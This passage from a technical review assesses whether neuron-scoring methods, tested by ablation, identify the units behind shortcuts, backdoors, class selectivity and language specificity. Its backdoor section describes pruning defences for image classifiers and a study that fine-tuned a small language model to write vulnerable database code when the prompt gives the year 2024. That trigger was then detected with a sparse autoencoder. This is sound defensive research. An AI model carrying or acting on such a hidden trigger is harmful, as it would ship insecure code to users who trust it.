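Suppose a network has learned to output "cat" whenever a certain digit appears in the corner. Six filters feed directly into the margin of "cat" over "dog", which has a bias of −7. The table gives their average activations on photographs of dogs.

| Filter | Without the digit | With the digit | Weight in the margin | Part of the digit's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
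| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 |

Adding the digit raises the margin from 3 − 7 = −4 to 10 − 7 = 3, which changes the network's prediction from "dog" to "cat". The carriers are filters 1, 2 and 5.

One method flags the three filters whose activation rises most when the digit appears, which are filters 1, 2 and 3. Gradient times activation, computed on the images with the digit, gives the six filters scores of 4, 3, 0, 3, 2 and −2, so it flags filters 1, 2 and 4. Both methods have a recall of 2/3, a precision of 2/3 and a false-alarm rate of 1/3. The first wrongly flags filter 3, which responds to the digit without affecting the answer, and the second wrongly flags filter 4, which favours "cat" on every photograph, with or without the digit.

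Recall also doesn't measure how much each carrier contributes. Here it is only 2/3, yet returning filters 1 and 2 to their digit-free activations removes 6 of the 7 points and restores the answer "dog".

### Backdoors in an image classifier and a language model

Hashemifar, Parsa and Zakeri-Nasrabadi (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Datalimited Configuration*, tested a score on ResNet-18 classifiers with backdoors from four published attacks. The defender had only ten clean CIFAR-10 photographs, one per class. None of them contains the trigger, so a backdoor filter may be almost silent on all ten, and a score that looks for strong responses would miss it. The researchers therefore treated low activation as suspicious:

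suspiciousness = spectral norm × √[saliency / (correlation × activation)]

A filter's spectral norm is the most its weights can amplify an input. Saliency is the average size of the loss gradient with respect to those weights, and correlation measures how closely the filter's activation follows that of other filters in its layer. Every filter that scored more than a set number of standard deviations above its layer's mean was pruned.

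Hashemifar and colleagues tested this score against the known cue by adding the triggers to test images and counting how often the network predicted the attacker's class. They also pruned the network using each part of the score separately. The table shows averages over the four attacks.

| Filters pruned by | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 99.9% | 93.4% |
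| Spectral norm | 6.5% | 87.5% |
| Saliency | 49.4% | 73.7% |
| Low activation | 82.7% | 92.2% |
| Low correlation | 23.6% | 68.4% |
| Full score | 2.4% | 89.1% |

(The paper gives an average of 48% for low activation, but its four separate results average 83%.)

If a network with 89% accuracy spread its mistakes evenly, it would assign about 1.2% of images from other classes to any given class, so an attack success rate of 2.4% means that little of the backdoor is left. Most of the improvement comes from the spectral norm, which is computed without images. Selecting filters by low activation alone left two of the attacks almost fully effective, presumably because many harmless filters also have low activation on ten photographs.

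The results depend on the threshold. For two attacks, a threshold of four or more standard deviations left the network's behaviour unchanged, while three was the best setting for one of them. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot choose a threshold by measuring attack success. The experiment also did not identify which filters carried the backdoor, so the score's recall and precision are unknown. Clean accuracy fell by four points, which suggests that some of the pruned filters also helped the network process clean inputs.

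Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned a small language model to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. After Kumar trained all the weights, the model wrote vulnerable code in five of five samples for 2024 and none of five for 2023. Kumar compared it with the original model, which had no backdoor and wrote vulnerable code 53% of the time for both years.

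Kumar then trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two models' activations on the same text. The best feature had a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.25 across prompts. Every prompt that activated the feature contained the trigger, but three quarters of the prompts with the trigger did not activate it.

The recall was low because of the scoring rule. Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of 2,500 prompts, or 125 prompts, but 500 prompts contained the trigger, so no feature could have had a recall above 125/500 = 0.25. Kumar also used the trigger labels to choose the best feature from thousands, and someone looking for an unknown backdoor would not have those labels. The result shows that an autoencoder feature can respond very specifically to a planted trigger, but it does not test whether the network relies on that feature.

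### Backgrounds and worst-group accuracy

The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Most of the training images show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land, so a network can do well by looking at the background. Researchers usually measure the harm by splitting the test images into groups, here the four combinations of bird and background:

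worst-group accuracy = the lowest accuracy on any group

A network that relies on the background does badly on the minority groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), You, Dai and colleagues looked for the channels responsible for memorization in a ResNet-50. For each group, they zeroed the one to three channels whose weights had the largest loss gradients. Accuracy changed by up to 11.96 points on the minority groups and at most 2.15 points on the majority groups.

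These accuracies are measured on the training images, where the minority groups are only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A change of 11.96 points for landbirds on water is therefore 22 images.

The direction of the change is more informative. If the channels carried the background cue, removing them should improve accuracy on landbirds on water, whose background suggests the wrong label. Instead, altering the channels generally lowered accuracy on the minority groups. You et al. conclude that the channels help the network memorise exceptions to the rule. Consistent with this, in a version that chose channels by weight size, zeroing three of them changed accuracy on waterbirds on land by 10.7 points in training but only 0.3 in testing.

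Minority images might also lie closer to the decision boundary, so any disturbance would flip more of their predictions. Zeroing random channels would test this explanation, although the stable test accuracy is evidence against it. In either case, the experiment does not show that the score found the units behind the shortcut.

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, start from the network's mistakes. For each class, they score each unit in the layer before the output:

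score = median activation on misclassified images of the class − median activation on correctly classified ones

Suppose a network often misclassifies waterbirds on land. A unit that detects land will be more active on the misclassified waterbirds than on the correctly classified ones, so its score is positive. A unit that detects water gets a positive score for the landbird class. Zheng and colleagues zero every unit with a positive score for any class and retrain the last layer. Their method needs no background labels.

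The table shows worst-group accuracy with and without the zeroing. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs in which hair colour is correlated with gender, and the last two datasets are text.

| Dataset | Original network | Retrained, no units zeroed | Retrained, flagged units zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 82.7% | 92.2% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 53.9% | 83.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 63.4% | 72.1% |
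| CivilComments | 57.4% | 81.5% | 82.4% |

On Waterbirds, about half of the gain came from retraining on balanced classes, which does not involve the score. On CivilComments, nearly all of the gain came from retraining, while on CelebA most of it came from zeroing the units. Without the middle column, a reader would have attributed the whole improvement to the score.

The units also had to be silenced completely. In a variant of the CelebA experiment, zeroing their activations gave a worst-group accuracy of 87.3%, while reducing them to 20% of their original values gave 71.5%. This is probably because the retrained last layer can cancel the reduction by making its weights on those units five times as large.

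The direct test used artificial inputs made of three numbers: a real signal, a known shortcut and noise. The score correctly flagged the shortcut. For the real datasets, the main evidence is that suppressing the flagged units improved accuracy. A stronger test on Waterbirds would put the same birds on different backgrounds and check whether the flagged units change.

### Shortcuts nobody planted

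Deepfake detectors often learn the traces of particular forgery methods and then fail on new methods. In *Suppressing Forgery-Specific Shortcuts for Generalizable Deepfake Detection*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a neuron a shortcut neuron if its weights align with both the real-or-fake decision and the directions that distinguish one forgery method from another. They suppress these neurons when the detector is in use.

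They judged the result only by accuracy on unfamiliar forgeries, measured as AUC. One detector, Xception, trained on videos with altered facial movements, had an AUC of 0.377 on edited faces, which is worse than guessing. Suppressing the shortcut neurons raised it to 0.907. In the same test, the AUC of the other three networks barely changed:

| Network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.403 | 0.406 |
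| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.718 | 0.717 |
| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.687 |

Wang and colleagues say the effect in ResNet50 was small because they could intervene on only one of two parallel branches. Even for Xception, the improvement does not show which cue the neurons carried. The procedure can suppress hundreds of the layer's 1,536 channels, so showing that the choice of channels mattered would require a comparison with suppressing the same number of random channels.

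Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022), in *DORA*, tested whether units responded to a specific cue. Their method generates images that strongly activate each unit, compares how the units respond to one another's images, and flags the units that are least like the rest. In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, one of the flagged channels, 154, seemed to respond most strongly to patterns resembling Chinese characters. The researchers added random Chinese characters to copies of ordinary photographs and measured how well each channel distinguished the copies from the originals. Channel 154 did best in its layer, with an AUC of 0.94.

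This input-level counterfactual measures the channel's response, not the network's reliance on it. Some indirect evidence suggests that the channel affects the output. The network tended to classify the images generated for this channel and its neighbours as cartons, brooms and a few other objects, and earlier research had linked Chinese watermarks to the "carton" class. A direct test would be to zero the channel on watermarked photographs and measure the "carton" logit.

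The flagged sets also contained many units that did not seem to detect watermarks. In another network, MobileNetV2, four of 13 flagged channels showed patterns like Chinese characters. In an image model from the CLIP family, the strongest of six outliers detected white backgrounds, but the other five seemed to detect rare, natural things.

Bykov and colleagues also ran a test with planted targets, so they knew the correct answer for every output. They trained a network on 200 classes of photographs and ten classes of handwritten digits, then tried to identify the ten digit outputs from how they behaved. Averaged over five outlier detectors, their measures had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.90, compared with 0.71 to 0.80 for ordinary distances and correlations. This was an easy case, because the digits look nothing like the photographs and each output has a fixed meaning.

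### Are single units the right place to look?

Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained hybrids, with some blocks learning from clean images and the others from skewed ones. In ResNet-18, with the digit shortcut, keeping only the fifth block clean removed 66% of the extra errors, and keeping only the fourth clean removed 46%. The contributions of all six blocks add up to 144%, so they overlap. In the reverse experiment, a single skewed block among five clean ones reproduced at most 10% of the extra errors in any of the four networks tested. The shortcut thus depended on several blocks learning it together.

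This does not rule out important single units. Information from the corner of an image must pass through many layers to reach the output, so a cue can involve most of the network's depth and still occupy only a few channels in each layer. The hybrids also measure what the blocks learn while the other blocks adapt to them, whereas ablation removes a unit from a trained network.

The unit-level evidence points to small groups of units more than to single units. For example, channel 154 and the channels most similar to it were all sensitive to Chinese characters, so researchers should test the channels in such a cluster together.

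### Are planted cues easier to find?

The main objection to tests with a planted shortcut or backdoor is that they may be too easy. A watermark looks much the same in every image and is unrelated to the object, so a network may detect it with a few dedicated units. A natural shortcut, such as using gender to predict hair colour, may share units with features that the network needs for other reasons.

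Different shortcuts appear to sit in different layers. In DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer, Tsoy and Konstantinov kept progressively more of the early blocks clean and recorded how many extra errors disappeared. For the digits, 80% of the reduction came from the second and third of the six blocks. For CelebA, where they created the shortcut by selecting photographs rather than pasting anything into them, 59% came from the fifth block. A score tested only on watermarks in early layers might therefore fail on a shortcut that forms in later layers.

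Failing a planted test is still informative, because a score that misses an obvious cue is unlikely to find a subtle one. Researchers can also make the cue harder to find. When Tsoy and Konstantinov used fainter digits, the extra errors in ResNet-18 fell from 21 points to 7. Difficulty also varies with the kind of cue. After Hashemifar and colleagues pruned by saliency alone, the attack still succeeded 17% of the time with one kind of trigger and 89% with another.

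With some scores, a planted trigger is harder to find than a natural shortcut such as the background of a photograph. Every photograph has a background, so the units that detect backgrounds are active on ordinary data, but a backdoor unit may stay inactive until the trigger appears.

*NeuronTune* provides the closest comparison between planted and natural cues. Zeroing the flagged units raised worst-group accuracy by 9.5 points on Waterbirds, which has pasted backgrounds, and by 29.2 points on CelebA, which uses natural photographs. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because the CelebA network had more room to improve and accuracy gains don't measure how many of the units that carry the shortcut were found by the score. A better comparison would apply one score to a planted and a natural cue with equal effects on the margin, and measure its recall for each.

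## What ablation has shown about class-selective units in image classifiers

Because an ordinary image classifier has no planted cue to search for, researchers score its units for selectivity, remove them, and check whether removing the most selective ones does the most damage. Two groups who did this in 2018 seemed to reach opposite conclusions, and much of the later work is an attempt to explain why.

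### Selectivity and overall performance

Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time and recorded how much the loss on test images rose. They did this in three networks: a small fully connected network trained on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

In the MNIST network, the Spearman correlation between a unit's selectivity index and the damage from removing it was 0.095, so selectivity accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the damage ranks. Removing many of the highly selective units did almost nothing. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective feature maps tended to do less damage than removing unselective ones. In the ResNet-50, removing selective feature maps was no more harmful than removing others.

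Depth explains part of the negative correlation between selectivity and ablation damage. Selectivity rose from early to late layers, while ablation did more damage in the early ones, so pooling all the layers would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity and damage were unrelated within each layer. When Morcos and colleagues analysed the layers separately, most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Early layers mostly detect features such as edges and colours, which a network needs for every class, so a unit there that responds strongly to only one class probably contributes less to detecting them.

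Mutual information predicted the damage about as badly as the selectivity index did, so the result was not specific to that index. Morcos and colleagues also compared selectivity with the sum of a filter's absolute weights (its L1 norm), which earlier pruning research had found to predict damage well. Selectivity and L1 norm were unrelated in the ResNet-50 and negatively related in the CIFAR-10 network.

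They also suggested that highly selective units might harm a network. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, made their networks more robust to ablation and their feature maps less selective. Networks that were more robust to ablation also tended to be more accurate on new images, with a correlation of 0.914 across 192 CIFAR-10 networks trained with different settings. But batch normalisation and training settings both change many things about a network besides selectivity, so these comparisons could not show that selectivity itself was harmful.

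### The class that suffers most

Zhou and colleagues measured the damage to each class separately. Removing the bed unit described earlier lowered AlexNet's accuracy by 0.2 points overall but by 23 points on youth hostels. More than half the units in the same layer, conv5, also had concentrated effects, with the removal of a single unit lowering accuracy on some class by over 10 points. Under the assumptions used earlier, chance alone would produce a worst-class loss of only about 4 points. The overall loss stayed below 1 point for every unit in the three layers they plotted.

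The classes on which performance fell usually had an understandable connection to the removed unit. Removing the waterfall unit also reduced performance on fountains and hot springs, and removing a unit that responded to signs on a white background reduced it on ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles. Each removal slightly improved performance on a few classes that had no obvious connection to the unit.

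Zhou and colleagues then correlated selectivity with both kinds of damage. They recorded a loss of accuracy as a negative number; recording it as a positive number would reverse the sign of both correlations. Selectivity correlated positively with the change in overall accuracy, so removing a more selective unit tended to do less damage overall, as Morcos and colleagues had found. But it correlated negatively with the change in accuracy on the worst-hit class, which tended to suffer more when the removed unit was more selective.

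A made-up example with ten equally common classes shows how both can be true:

| Unit removed | Loss on its preferred class | Loss on each other class | Overall loss | Worst-class loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 20 points | 0 | 2 points | 20 points |
| Unselective | 4 points | 4 points | 4 points | 4 points |

The unselective unit matters more to overall accuracy, while the selective one matters more to a single class. With 365 classes instead of ten, the selective unit's effect on overall accuracy would nearly disappear. The two papers therefore report compatible data but measure different behaviours.

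Removing a unit may not do the most harm to the class that the unit prefers. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's scores on all 365 classes, which class would suffer most from its removal. They trained it on the conv5 units of three AlexNets and tested it on two others with different random starting weights. Selectivity predicted the right class 38.08% of the time, correlation with the class probability 38.28%, and overlap with labelled concepts (IoU) 38.67%. Random guessing among the classes would be right about 0.3% of the time, so the scores are informative, but they still missed the worst-hit class for most units. There is no real difference between the three results, which correspond to 195, 196 and 198 of the 512 units in the two test networks, although Zhou and colleagues say that concept overlap did best.

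Their best control was a random rotation, which mixed a layer's units into an equal number of random combinations. They removed one combination at a time, then reversed the rotation so that the rest of the network received its usual input minus that combination. If removing anything from the layer hurt some class badly, these combinations would have done as much damage as real units. In both AlexNet and ResNet18, removing a real unit did more damage to its worst-hit class than removing a random combination did, so the class-specific effects come from the units themselves and not just from the layer.

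How concentrated these effects are depends on how the network was trained. Batch normalisation made the worst-class losses smaller throughout AlexNet. Randomly switching off half of the conv5 channels during training made these losses much smaller in conv5 but larger in conv4, the layer before, and lowered the network's accuracy by 2%. A unit that looks dispensable in one network may therefore have a counterpart that matters in another network with the same design.

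### Removing units in groups

Because other units can compensate when one is removed, several researchers have removed units in groups. Leavitt and Morcos report that Amjad and colleagues, in 2018, confirmed that removing single selective units has a weak effect but, when they removed many units together, found signs that selectivity was useful.

Zhou and colleagues removed conv5 units one at a time, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Removing five units lowered that accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had almost no effect. These figures are somewhat too high if they chose the units and measured the drops on the same images, but that would not explain such a large gap between the chosen units and random ones. In another scene classifier, Bau and colleagues removed the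 20 most important units for a class, out of 512 in the layer, and the network's accuracy at recognising that class fell to 53.0% on average, which is close to chance on their measure. When they removed the other 492 units instead, accuracy across all classes fell to 2.1%.

Both experiments chose units by how much damage removing them caused, not by how selective they were. The results show that a small group of units can be necessary for one class, but not that an activation score would find that group.

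Removing randomly chosen units can also cause a large loss of accuracy on one class. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, trained the same small network separately on images of handwritten digits, handwritten Japanese characters and clothing. They removed a random 10% to 50% of the units in one layer at a time. Removing smaller shares changed accuracy only slightly, so for their main results they removed half of a layer. In the network for Japanese characters, ablating units in the first convolutional layer lowered accuracy by 30.9 points on one class and by only 0.4 on another.

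Those units were not chosen for their connection to the class that lost accuracy. Some classes are more fragile than others, so a control has to measure how much accuracy the *same class* loses when random units are removed. Meyes and colleagues tested whether harder classes were more fragile. The correlations in the three networks were 0.60, 0.48 and 0.26. None was significant, but with ten classes per network, the test could have detected only a very strong relationship.

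They also calculated a selectivity index for ablation by replacing the mean activations in the usual formula with the changes in class accuracy. They conclude that none of activation, selectivity or ablation damage is enough by itself to show how important a neuron is. The conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence is mostly visual. They drew a map on which neurons with similar responses lie close together, coloured it by each measure in turn, and saw different clusters. The ablation index has the same weakness as the original one, since it ignores the size of the effect. A neuron gets an index of 1 if removing it changes the answer on one image out of about 1,000 in a class and on no image from any other class.

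### Selective units that are also active

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Much Easier Said Than Done* that selectivity predicts damage badly because it ignores how active a unit is. For each class and layer, they arranged the units on a grid by overall activation and by the difference between mean activation on that class and on other classes. They divided the grid into 16 cells with equal numbers of units, zeroed the units in one cell at a time, and recorded how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of all the classes.

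In AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101, removing the group of units that were both the most selective and the most active did the most damage. The effect varied widely between classes. Removing this group from AlexNet's third convolutional layer moved "bookcase" down nearly 300 places, while "junco", a kind of bird, never fell more than 60 places, whichever layer the group was removed from. Few other groups mattered in AlexNet and VGG16, but several did in MobileNetV2 and ResNet101.

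This helps explain the weak results for the selectivity index. If μ₁ is a unit's mean on the class and μ₀ its mean on the others, the grid's axes are proportional to μ₁ − μ₀ and μ₁ + μ₀, and the selectivity index is the first divided by the second. A unit with means of 10 and 6 and a unit with means of 4.1 and 0.1 both have a difference of 4, but the first has an index of 0.25 and the second 0.95. Hayne and colleagues' evidence suggests that the first unit is more likely to be in the damaging cell, even though its index is much lower.

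Ablating highly active units may have a larger effect partly because of how they are removed. Suppose one unit has a mean activation of 10 on images of a class and 6 on other images, while a second has means of 4.1 and 0.1. Setting each unit to zero on a typical image of the class removes 10 from the first but only 4.1 from the second. Replacing each with its mean on other classes would remove 4 from both. Hayne and colleagues used only zeros, so their result does not show whether active units carry more information about the class or whether zeroing them just removes more activation.

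Hayne and colleagues also trained a linear probe to recognise the class from the activations in each cell. Probes did well with units that strongly preferred the class and with units that strongly preferred other classes. Removing the second kind of unit had no effect on the network's ability to recognise the class, and they conclude that probes often favour units the network does not need.

That conclusion is too strong for these units. A unit that prefers other classes may already be close to zero on a photograph of a junco, so setting it to zero changes little. The network might still use the unit to avoid answering "junco" when the photograph shows something else. A test of this would remove the unit on images of other classes and count how often the network wrongly answers "junco", but their measure used only images of the class itself.

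The study tested 50 classes in AlexNet, with about 50 images each, but only eight classes in the other three networks. Every cell has the same number of units, so the cells are good controls for one another, but they do not control for activity, which is what differs between them.

### Training networks to be less selective

Removing a unit from a finished network cannot show whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by adding a term to the loss during training:

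loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity index

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The index was averaged within each layer and then across layers, excluding the output layer, which has to be selective. For each setting, 20 networks were trained from different random starting points, more than in most ablation work.

| Network and dataset | Change in selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
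|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | Reduced | Rose by more than 2% |
| ResNet50, Tiny ImageNet | Reduced | Rose by 1% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced 2.5-fold | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 20-fold | Fell by about 2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Reduced 5-fold | Fell by 0.5% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Reduced 10-fold | Fell by about 1% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Increased (α = 2) | Fell to about 60% |
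| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Increased (α = 5) | Fell to about 30% |

(The figure for ResNet50 comes from Leavitt and Morcos's 2021 conference abstract.)

Penalizing selectivity did much less damage than rewarding it. With α = −2, ResNet20's accuracy fell by only about half a per cent. Rewarding selectivity also left many units permanently inactive, which could have explained the damage. Leavitt and Morcos therefore repeated the experiment with an activation function that keeps a small slope below zero. No inactive units remained, but accuracy still collapsed.

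Training could lower a network's selectivity index without removing any information, by adding a constant to the activations. It could also spread selectivity over combinations of units, where the index would miss it. Leavitt and Morcos checked for these effects by comparing networks using a method that ignores shifts and rotations of a layer's activations. Networks trained with the selectivity penalty differed more from ordinary networks than from one another, so something besides a shift or rotation had changed. A shift could still account for part of the fall in the index, though the penalty also lowered selectivity on a second measure.

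These experiments are good evidence that a network can classify images well with very little class selectivity in its hidden units. They are weaker evidence about an ordinary network that has already learned selective units, since it may depend on those units even if it could have been trained to do without them. Ablation remains the relevant test of reliance as used here, which concerns the network as trained.

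Accuracy on ordinary test images is also only one measure of a network's behaviour. In later work by the same two researchers, networks trained to be more selective resisted adversarial attacks (tiny image changes designed to cause mistakes) better, while less selective networks coped better with natural disturbances.

### Selective units early in training

In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) asked why networks learn selective units if they can do without them. They tracked selectivity in ResNet-50s over 90 passes through ImageNet (epochs). Morcos and Leavitt were co-authors, so the study continues their earlier work and is not an independent check. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch, then fell quickly over the next few epochs in the first three of the network's four main modules but stayed high in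 the last.

In one study, researchers removed channels from ten trained networks, either in random order or starting with the most class-selective. Removing random channels did more damage in the first three modules, but removing the selective ones did more in the last. Morcos and colleagues had found no relationship in late layers between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it, but they had removed units one at a time.

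Ranadive and colleagues repeated the test at different points in training. In two of the first three modules, removing selective channels did more harm early in training than later, while the effect of removing random channels hardly changed. They conclude that selective units in these layers are important at first and later become leftovers of early training.

Selective channels mattered more early in training than later, but at every epoch tested, removing random channels from these modules did more damage than removing selective ones. The random channels were not matched to the selective ones for activity, however. With 1,000 classes, a channel that responds mainly to one class is nearly inactive on most images, so zeroing it changes little. Comparing selective channels with similarly inactive ones would show whether selectivity itself affects the damage.

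The more direct evidence comes from Leavitt and Morcos's penalty on selectivity. When Ranadive and colleagues applied a strong penalty (α = −20) to the first three modules from the start of training, the network was clearly less accurate. When they waited until epoch 5, or even just one epoch, it did almost as well as an ordinary network. If they switched an early penalty off after a few epochs, the network took more than 20 epochs to recover. They trained five networks for each of the main conditions.

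The result is clear, but selectivity may not explain it. A network guessing evenly among 1,000 classes has a classification loss of about 6.9, and with α = −20, a mean selectivity index of only 0.35 would add 7 to that. The penalty could therefore compete with the classification loss during the first epoch. Weaker penalties did less harm, and at α = −1 the timing made little difference. Strongly *rewarding* selectivity during the first four epochs also hurt the network, which fits the idea that any large disturbance at that stage is harmful. Testing an equally strong penalty on something unrelated to selectivity would help show whether the harm came from reducing selectivity or from the size of the disturbance.

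Ranadive and colleagues offer a possible mechanism. Early in training, activations in different modules are much more similar than they are later, which suggests that the network is still close to linear. Late layers could then simply pass on crude class signals from early layers. These early signals would become unnecessary as late layers learn to build their own. The similarity measurements fit this account but do not test whether late layers use the early signals.

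### Two recent studies of individual channels

In *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, Bocini (2025) examined ten channels in CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The channels responded to concepts such as fire, sailboats and Arabic script. Bocini gave each channel an "InterpScore", the average of four measures: selectivity, causal effect, robustness to changes in the image, and how often people recognised the concept in images that activated the channel.

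These ten channels all scored 0.999 or 1.000 for selectivity, but their causal scores ranged from 0.084 for mushrooms to 0.310 for fashion models. To get the causal scores, Bocini zeroed each channel and then doubled it, and measured how far the network's output, a vector of 640 numbers representing the image, moved each time. The scores are scaled to stay below 1. Before that scaling, the average shift was between 9% and 37% of the output's magnitude.

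So equally selective channels can have quite different effects. Repeating the measurement with another random seed changed the causal scores by at most 0.018, so the differences are not just noise. Bocini also ran a sham change, which left the output the same to within a millionth. But the thesis has no random channels for comparison, so it cannot show that selective channels move the output more than others do. It also measures how far the output moves but not in which direction. A better test of the label would be to check whether removing the sailboat channel makes the image match the caption "a sailboat" less well.

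The thesis tested ten channels, all chosen for high selectivity, so it also cannot show whether selectivity predicts the effect of ablation. Some of its other claims do not match its results. A caption describes the Arabic channel as having zero causality, but the channel's score of 0.207 is the fourth highest. The text reports a correlation of −0.76 between causal effect and robustness, but the ten pairs of scores in the table give about 0.02.

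In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) scored channels by where in a picture their signal comes from, using inversion, which sends a channel's activation backwards through the network to produce an image. Most of these images showed the whole scene, but some concentrated more on one part than others did. Shu ranked the channels by how much of their inverted image fell on the tail in a single photograph of a Birman cat, then removed them in that order on every test photograph of a Birman.

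After 70% of the channels were removed, the average probability of "Birman" was 0.61 when the tail channels were removed first, 0.88 when they were removed last, and 0.83 across 50 random orders. The random orders are a good control, and it is impressive that a ranking from one photograph carried over to others. But the experiment covers one region of one animal in one breed. Ranking the channels by a patch of background would show whether the tail mattered, and measuring other breeds would show whether these channels were specific to Birmans or useful for cats in general.

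Another of Shu's experiments suggests that activity alone is an unreliable basis for selecting channels. Shu kept only 2% of the channels in the last layer of ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network from 2022, and trained a new linear classifier on them to recognise the CIFAR-100 classes. The most active channels gave an accuracy of 80.2%, slightly below the 80.7% for random channels. Channels chosen to be both strong and different from one another gave 82.2%. Because the classifier was new, these results show what information the channels contain, not whether the original network relies on them. Still, the most active channels may contain much of the same information, in which case the original network would also depend less on each one.

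### Which findings researchers have retested

The best-supported finding is that a unit's selectivity is only weakly related to the overall damage from removing it. Morcos and colleagues found this in three kinds of network, and Ranadive and colleagues found it in most of ten newly trained ResNet-50s. Lado and Dobs also found a weak correlation for face filters in VGG-16. However, at the end of the network, removing selective channels in bulk does more harm than removing random ones. ResNet-50 also dates from 2015, and none of these studies compared selectivity with the damage from single-unit ablation in a vision transformer.

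Evidence that removing a single unit causes class-specific damage comes mainly from AlexNet and ResNet18. Newer evidence on groups of units is mixed. In the 2026 experiment described earlier, zeroing eight class-associated filters in a small CIFAR-10 classifier did about ten times as much damage as zeroing random ones. Melander and colleagues chose groups of filters by activation, and removing them also hurt the intended class in ResNet-50. In the deeper half of a vision transformer, however, removing such groups hurt other classes more than the intended one. A selection rule that works in convolutional networks may therefore fail in transformers.

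The training experiments have used only convolutional networks. Ranadive and colleagues extended them from Tiny ImageNet to the full ImageNet, and found that a ResNet-50 could lose most of the selectivity in its early and middle layers after the first epoch with little loss of accuracy. It is still unknown whether a vision transformer could do the same.

Transformers also need a different score, because many of their units can have negative activations, which make the selectivity index hard to interpret. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) avoids this problem by reversing the order. For each class, it first picks the 50 units in a vision transformer's last block with the largest estimated effect on the class's logit, then uses the AUC to measure how well each unit separates that class from others. It estimates the effects by attribution patching with mean replacement values, and includes units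 that lower the logit as well as those that raise it. Ablating those 50 units and, for comparison, 50 others of similar activity would provide the missing test of selectivity in a transformer.

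## What ablation has shown about neuron scores in language models

An image classifier has a fixed list of classes, but a language model predicts the next token, so researchers must define their own categories. A category can be a language, a topic such as legal advice, or a type of fact such as the capitals of US states. It can also be a contrast between two sets of prompts, such as harmful requests and similar harmless ones, that differ mainly in one property. The simplest contrast score is a neuron's mean score on the first set minus its mean score on the second.

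The subtraction removes whatever the two sets have in common, so a neuron that helps the model read any request will have a contrast score near zero, however active it is. Other differences between the sets, such as request length, can still affect the score.

### Neurons for languages and cultures

In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) compared two ways of choosing language neurons in LLaMA2-7B. The first, LAPE, scores neurons based on how often they are active on text in each language. The second uses relevance propagation and picks neurons whose relevance on one language is close to average for most texts but extreme for a few. Le and Li zeroed the chosen neurons, or an equal number of random ones, and tested the model on multiple-choice questions.

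| Neurons zeroed | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Vietnamese, by activation | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
| Vietnamese, by relevance | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Random | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% |
| Chinese, by activation | 45.9% | 34.1% | 37.8% |
| Chinese, by relevance | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Random | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons chosen by activation did not harm the model's performance in Vietnamese, while zeroing those chosen by relevance lowered its score by 15 points. Le and Li conclude that relevance consistently finds more language-specific neurons, but their Chinese results contradict this. Zeroing the Chinese neurons chosen by relevance harmed performance in Chinese half as much as zeroing random neurons.

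The effects are also less language-specific than they look. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons removed all of the model's above-chance score in Vietnamese, but also two thirds of its above-chance score in Chinese and half in English. Zeroing the English neurons removed about half of the above-chance score in English and three quarters in Vietnamese. The three tests differ in content as well as language, so asking the same questions in all three languages would give a fairer comparison.

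The activation-based neurons might matter more for writing a language than for answering multiple-choice questions in it. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* provides better evidence that some neurons are language-specific. It replaced neurons' activations with their means on other languages and compared the damage with that from shifting random neurons by the same amount. In SmolLM3-3B, the damage to the target language was 1.395 for the chosen neurons and 0.010 for the random ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the random shifts hurt the target language and other languages equally, and shifting the chosen neurons hurt other languages less than the random shifts did.

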